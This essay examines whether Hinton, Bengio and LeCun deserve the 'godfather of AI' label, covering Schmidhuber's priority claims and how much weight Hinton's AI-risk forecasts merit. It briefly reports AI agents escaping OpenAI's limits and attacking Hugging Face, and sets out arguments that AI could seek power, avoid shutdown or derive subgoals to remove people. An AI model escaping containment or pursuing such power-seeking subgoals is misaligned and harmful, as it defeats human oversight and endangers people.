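Schmidhuber's 2015 critique responded to a survey of deep learning that the three had published in Nature. He complained that they "heavily cite each other" and leave out the people who started the field. They had also written that researchers brought together by CIFAR revived interest in deep networks around 2006, which he took to mean their own labs. He holds that inventors should get credit for inventing and popularizers for popularizing, and that anyone who reinvents something and later learns of the original must say so.

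He has since applied the rule to both prizes. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (2022), he announced a point-by-point critique of the Turing lecture and of ACM's reasons for the Turing Award. In March 2025, he replied to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), a mailing-list notice for a discussion of the physics prize. He called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" and said that none of the important algorithms of modern AI came from Hopfield or Hinton.

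The rule is hard to argue with. Hinton wrote on Reddit that he and his co-authors "did not know the history" when they first published, and Rumelhart said much the same. That is a good excuse for 1986 but not for 2015, when the three still left Linnainmaa out of their survey. Schmidhuber uses "plagiarism" for unintentional cases too, but most readers will take it to mean copying. Hinton and Rumelhart seem unlikely to have copied Linnainmaa's Finnish thesis, given the story that Hinton tried to talk Rumelhart out of backpropagation.

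Schmidhuber also has a large stake in the outcome. Six of the nine points in his 2015 critique involve work by his own group. His judgments that newer methods resemble older ones are therefore worth checking, since any new method resembles some older one if the description is loose enough. His stake doesn't make his dates wrong, and the Nobel committee also cites Linnainmaa, Werbos, Fukushima and LSTM.

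In 2022 LeCun proposed JEPA, a design in which a network predicts an abstract representation of missing data instead of the data themselves. In 2026 Schmidhuber claimed that JEPA was essentially a method he had published in 1992, in which two networks learn representations that are informative about their own inputs and predictable from each other. Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces LeCun's reply, in which he said that he had written down f(x) = 0 in high school, that every theory is a special case of it, and "Hence, I invented everything."

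The joke contains a real argument that publishing a general scheme is not the same as inventing every working system that fits it. It has some force against Schmidhuber's claims about JEPA and about generative adversarial networks, which he traces to a pair of competing networks he described in 1990, but it does not apply to Linnainmaa, who published the actual algorithm.

A similar question arises about the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Schmidhuber traces it to his 1991 networks. In *Five Months in Munich*, the Substack writer akmaier credits him with early work on attention but says the particular combination of parts that worked on large amounts of real text came from the 2017 transformer paper.

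### Which omissions matter for which title

Earlier work by Rosenblatt, Ivakhnenko, Amari, Linnainmaa, Werbos and Fukushima counts against calling Hinton, Bengio or LeCun the "father of deep learning". Each of the six published something essential before any of the three did, which leaves very little for which the three have clear priority. Their strongest claims are to developing the field. They showed what backpropagation could do, got convolutional networks reading checks, and made word representations work on real sentences. The label leaves out their partners in this development, above all Rumelhart, Sejnowski and Krizhevsky.

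If "godfather" means a sponsor, most of the early contributors do not weaken the three men's claim to the label. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were trying to raise a field of neural networks, at some sacrifice, while Linnainmaa was not. LeCun told Communications of the ACM, for *Neural Net Worth*, that he had discovered Hinton through a paper written in coded language to get around the taboo on neural nets. He also said that experimental results, not theorems, eventually convinced people. Those results required bigger datasets and faster processors, so somebody had to keep working on the idea until the hardware was good enough.

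The three were not the only ones who kept working on neural networks during the unpopular years. Schmidhuber and Hochreiter developed LSTM in the same period, and Schmidhuber's group had Swiss, German and European Union funding rather than Canadian. Even in the sponsor's sense, then, "the godfathers" is too small a group. It also leaves out Rumelhart, who in the 1980s set up six months of regular meetings with Hinton and the psychologist James McClelland to go through everything on neural networks. The book that came out of those meetings helped revive the field. According to the University of Toronto, Hinton has named Rumelhart and Sejnowski as his two main mentors.

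The missing citations count against calling Hinton, Bengio and LeCun either "fathers" or "godfathers" of AI. A "father" who leaves out earlier inventors claims too much credit, and a "godfather", though he doesn't claim to be the inventor, has a particular responsibility to say who the inventors were.

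## Whether the label gives their views on AI risk too much weight

In September 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and asked him about Hinton's warnings. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill thought Klein was relying on Hinton's reputation, and responded on his blog, The Observation Deck. *Fool's Expertise* (2026) argues that Hinton's claims go far beyond his expertise. Hinton knows how to build neural networks, but forecasting what AI will do to a society also requires knowing what radiologists do all day, how hard it is to make a virus, and how armies guard nuclear weapons. A catastrophe usually has a long chain of causes, and understanding one of them doesn't mean understanding the others.

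Cantrill doesn't mention the nickname, but it plausibly makes the problem worse. "Godfather of AI" sounds as if Hinton's expertise includes the consequences of AI, whereas readers could at least tell from "Godfather of neural networks" what he was an expert in.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman dealt with the general problem in a 2001 paper, "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" He asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and named five kinds of evidence:

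- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A nickname is at best a loose summary of someone's credentials, and the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize do that job better.

### Critics of the label and critics of the views

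In May 2023, the technology critic Paris Marx called Hinton the "supposed" godfather of AI in the newsletter Disconnect and complained that the coverage of him distracted people from present harms, such as the power AI gives employers over employees. After Hinton won the Nobel Prize, Marx wrote a column for the Toronto Star, which Disconnect reposted with the line "Don't listen to the 'godfather of AI'". The column granted that Hinton's contributions were important but argued that people need not turn to him for answers about the social consequences of AI.

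Marx also claimed that chatbots only appear to be intelligent and that the threat to humanity was still science fiction. By October 2026, AI agents had escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as Constantin (2026) recounted in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Cantrill blames the escape on an ordinary failure of containment, but the attack still makes the threat harder to dismiss as science fiction.

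Huang criticized the forecasts but not the nickname. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he told Klein, according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). Townhall used the nickname in its headline, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), because a mistake by a "godfather" attracts more attention than one by a computer scientist. Of these critics, only Marx questions the nickname itself, mostly with one adjective.

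The objection is most convincing when Hinton talks about something far from neural networks. On 13 October 2026, Common Dreams ran a headline about the "Godfather of AI" denouncing Donald Trump as a "corrupt, senile felon". The same day, the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna used the label ("kum" means godfather) in the headline of *Kum umjetne inteligencije* (2026), which also included his claim that Trump knows nothing about AI. Hinton had made both remarks to The Guardian. He is well placed to judge whether a politician understands AI, but his opinion of the president's character deserves no more weight than any other citizen's.

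Hinton's June 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett covers a similar range, from how networks learn to homemade viruses, the safety of Canadian banks and the corruption of elections, according to The Singju Post's transcript. When he voiced a suspicion about Elon Musk's motives, he said he had "no reason other than common sense to think this". The episode's title, which begins with "Godfather of AI", does not include a caveat like this.

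### Two of the three godfathers

Hinton usually puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He was still warning about AI in a November 2026 interview, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). A month earlier, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

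In 2023, Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20 percent, according to a quotation in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book about extinction risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a second-hand list that puts LeCun's figure below 0.01 percent. Hinton told Bartlett that LeCun expects people to stay in control of AI systems because people build them and will make them obedient. LeCun has not softened his view, judging by the "doom machine" headline in Capacity in May 2026.

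Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share the nickname and the Turing Award, but their estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Citing a "godfather of AI" therefore can't settle how large the risk is, because the answer depends on which of the three is cited.

In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* described them as two of the three Turing Award winners often considered "godfathers" of the modern AI movement. The description is accurate, but "two of the three" also sounds like a majority verdict. That majority is weak evidence about AI risk because ACM chose the three for their work on neural networks, not as a sample of experts on risk. The count also depends on who gets the title. In 2023 VentureBeat included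 Andrew Ng among the "godfathers", and Ng agreed with LeCun that the concerns were overblown, so including him changes the count to two of four.

Goldman had a further point about counting experts. A second believer adds evidence only if he would be more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. For the claim H that AI poses a serious extinction risk, the relevant ratio is:

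P(Bengio believes H, given that Hinton does and H is true) / P(Bengio believes H, given that Hinton does and H is false)

If Bengio had just copied Hinton, both probabilities would be 1, as would the ratio, and his signature would add no evidence. He probably didn't, since he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development in March 2023, before Hinton left Google. But the two have been close colleagues for decades and have presumably heard most of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. LeCun has much the same background and reached the opposite conclusion, so that background alone doesn't determine a person's view.

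### What each man stands to gain

People tend to believe a warning more when the speaker has given something up to make it. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and interviewers like to mention it. The host of One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025) brought it up in her introduction, right after the nickname and the Nobel Prize. His departure is evidence that he means what he says, although leaving at 75 was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for an engineer of 35. He also has a personal stake in the warning by now, since it is hard for anyone to give up a mission, and he told Bartlett that his "main mission" was to warn people how dangerous AI could be.

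Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, in June 2025. An organization like that depends on donors who take AI risk seriously, so he would find it awkward to change his mind. But he had already been warning about the risk for two years, so his view can't have come from LawZero.

LeCun worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, when he first dismissed the warnings. He then left to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to today's language models. Any AI company has an obvious reason to dislike talk of extinction, and AMI Labs also benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. Again, his opinion predates the company, since he was already saying in 2019 that human-level intelligence was some 50 mountains away.

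Huang has the plainest interest of anyone in the dispute, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need.

On this criterion Hinton comes out a little ahead, but only for sincerity. People give up good jobs for mistaken beliefs too.

### The radiologists

Critics' favorite example is Hinton's 2016 call to "stop training radiologists now", which he made because he thought software would soon interpret scans better than doctors. He expected this within five years, according to *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026). In March 2016 he had declined to predict anything more than five years ahead, so the forecast was at the limit of how far he thought he could predict.

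Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, described health systems struggling to staff the imaging teams around them. The shortage of 600 people in the article's headline is of technologists, who take the scans, not of the doctors Hinton was talking about. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad, but some critics exaggerate his forecast. Cantrill has him predicting that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, which goes well beyond saying that machines would read images better.

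Dans thinks that Hinton was right about the technology but misunderstood the radiologist's job. Besides reading images, radiologists compare them with symptoms, blood tests and earlier scans, decide whether a patient needs more tests, talk to other doctors and carry out some treatments themselves. Meanwhile, older populations and better scanners produced far more images to read. In a 2025 email to The New York Times, Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

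That same year, Hinton gave a good explanation of why such forecasts fail, one he had overlooked in 2016, though he didn't mention radiology. He said on One Decision that if AI made doctors five times more efficient, everyone could have five times as much medical care, because "there's no end to the amount of healthcare people could absorb".

Hinton bet his career on neural networks when most of the field told him they would fail, and he was right, so Huang is mistaken in saying that "all of his predictions have been wrong". That prediction was about what the technology could do, whereas the radiology forecast depended on how hospitals and patients would respond to it. This is roughly what we would expect if Cantrill is right, though two cases are not much of a track record.

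Some questions about extinction risk are close to Hinton's field, such as whether machines will become more intelligent than people and whether training can make them safe. Whether such a machine could kill everyone with a virus is largely a question for biologists. Cantrill recommends a study of extinction risk by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research organization RAND. They consulted 11 colleagues who knew about nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change or risk analysis, and deliberately left out AI experts. They asked what capabilities AI would need to cause extinction, and avoided predicting whether it would get them. That is a sensible division of labor, but it leaves the prediction to people like Hinton.

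### What other researchers think

In the survey people usually cite, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers, about 15 percent of those they had invited. One version of a question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4 percent for the next 100 years.

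Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is therefore two to four times the typical answer and about the same as the average. The typical answer is at least 500 times LeCun's figure. By this measure LeCun, not Hinton, is the outlier of the three. However, researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to fill in the survey, and the answers are now three years old. A newer survey on this scale would help, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used this one for comparison in November 2026.

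Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 percent. The models were trained on text written by people, and Hinton's estimate has been in the news for years, so their answers shouldn't count as 241 more experts agreeing with him.

Cantrill's objection applies to the human respondents too, since most of them are experts in machine learning, and that expertise doesn't guarantee that they have thought about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, found that many knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown. Those who knew least about safety also worried least. Perhaps reading about safety makes people worry more, or perhaps worried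 people are more likely to read about it.

### Arguments that don't need a godfather

A layperson can still reasonably take Hinton's alarm as some evidence, because he can check how neural networks behave and most readers can't. A strict rule that experts must stay in their own field would also have bad results. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton recalled that geologists rejected continental drift when Alfred Wegener, a climatologist, proposed it. Wegener was right even though the geologists had the credentials, but it was evidence such as matching fossils on either side of an ocean that vindicated him. Hinton added that when everyone else rejects a young researcher's idea, the idea is usually wrong.

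Hinton does give arguments, and a reader can judge them without knowing who he is. In the same interview he said that there are few examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones. The only good one he knew was a baby controlling its mother, which he said took a lot of evolution to bring about. The argument is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of cases, none of which involves something that people designed.

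Hinton also argues that AI systems could form dangerous subgoals. On One Decision, he explained that a system with the goal of getting from Britain to North America will work out that it first has to get to an airport. By the same process, he argues, a system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Ma (2026) put this claim in the headline *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. The conclusion that AI could end humanity also assumes that control over the world helps with almost any goal, that people can get in the way, and that nobody has managed to make the system care about people.

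LeCun would deny that last assumption, since he expects engineers to build obedient systems. Hinton replies that a network gets its behavior from data, so engineers control it about as much as parents control a child. Both men know a great deal about this question.

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is the claim whose weight depends most on who is making it. Huang said that it was "not grounded on science", and Hinton more or less agrees. He told Bartlett it was "just gut", and in August 2026 he told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess", according to Scribner. *If Anyone Builds It* records that in 2024 he had put his personal estimate at more than 50 percent. Constantin reported that Hinton answered Huang by saying nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. That is true if the warning comes from a mechanic who has looked at the brakes,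 but if it is another passenger's gut feeling, one would at least want to ask what the feeling was based on.

### Whether the label changes anyone's mind

In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Hinton said he hoped the Nobel Prize would make him "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". That claim is about neural networks, so it is much closer to the work that won him the prize than his fears about AI are. The summary above the interview describes a broader hope, that the prize would make people take his fears more seriously.

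None of the surveys above can show whether "Godfather of AI" is what psychologists call a source cue, information about a speaker that changes how much an audience believes the message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closest because it measures people's opinions before and after an event. But that audience already put the risk at 50.5 percent on average beforehand, and comparing the same people before and after can't separate the effect of a speaker's title from the effect of the speaker's arguments. A proper test would give randomly chosen groups of readers the same warning, attributed to "the Godfather of AI", "a Nobel Prize winner", "a computer scientist" or nobody, and then ask each group how likely they think extinction is.

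Experiments on other topics suggest how the label might affect readers. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on atomic submarines, came either from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. If the label works the same way, a single headline would have little lasting effect, but people who read about Hinton see the label again every few weeks, which may renew its influence.

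In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and a colleague told some students that their university might introduce a new exam the next year, and others that it might do so in ten years. The first group, who might have to take the exam, responded mainly to the quality of the arguments for it, and the second mainly to the expertise of the source. If people respond to claims about AI risk in the same way, the nickname would have most influence on those who think the risk has nothing to do with them, and these people are the least likely to read past the headline.
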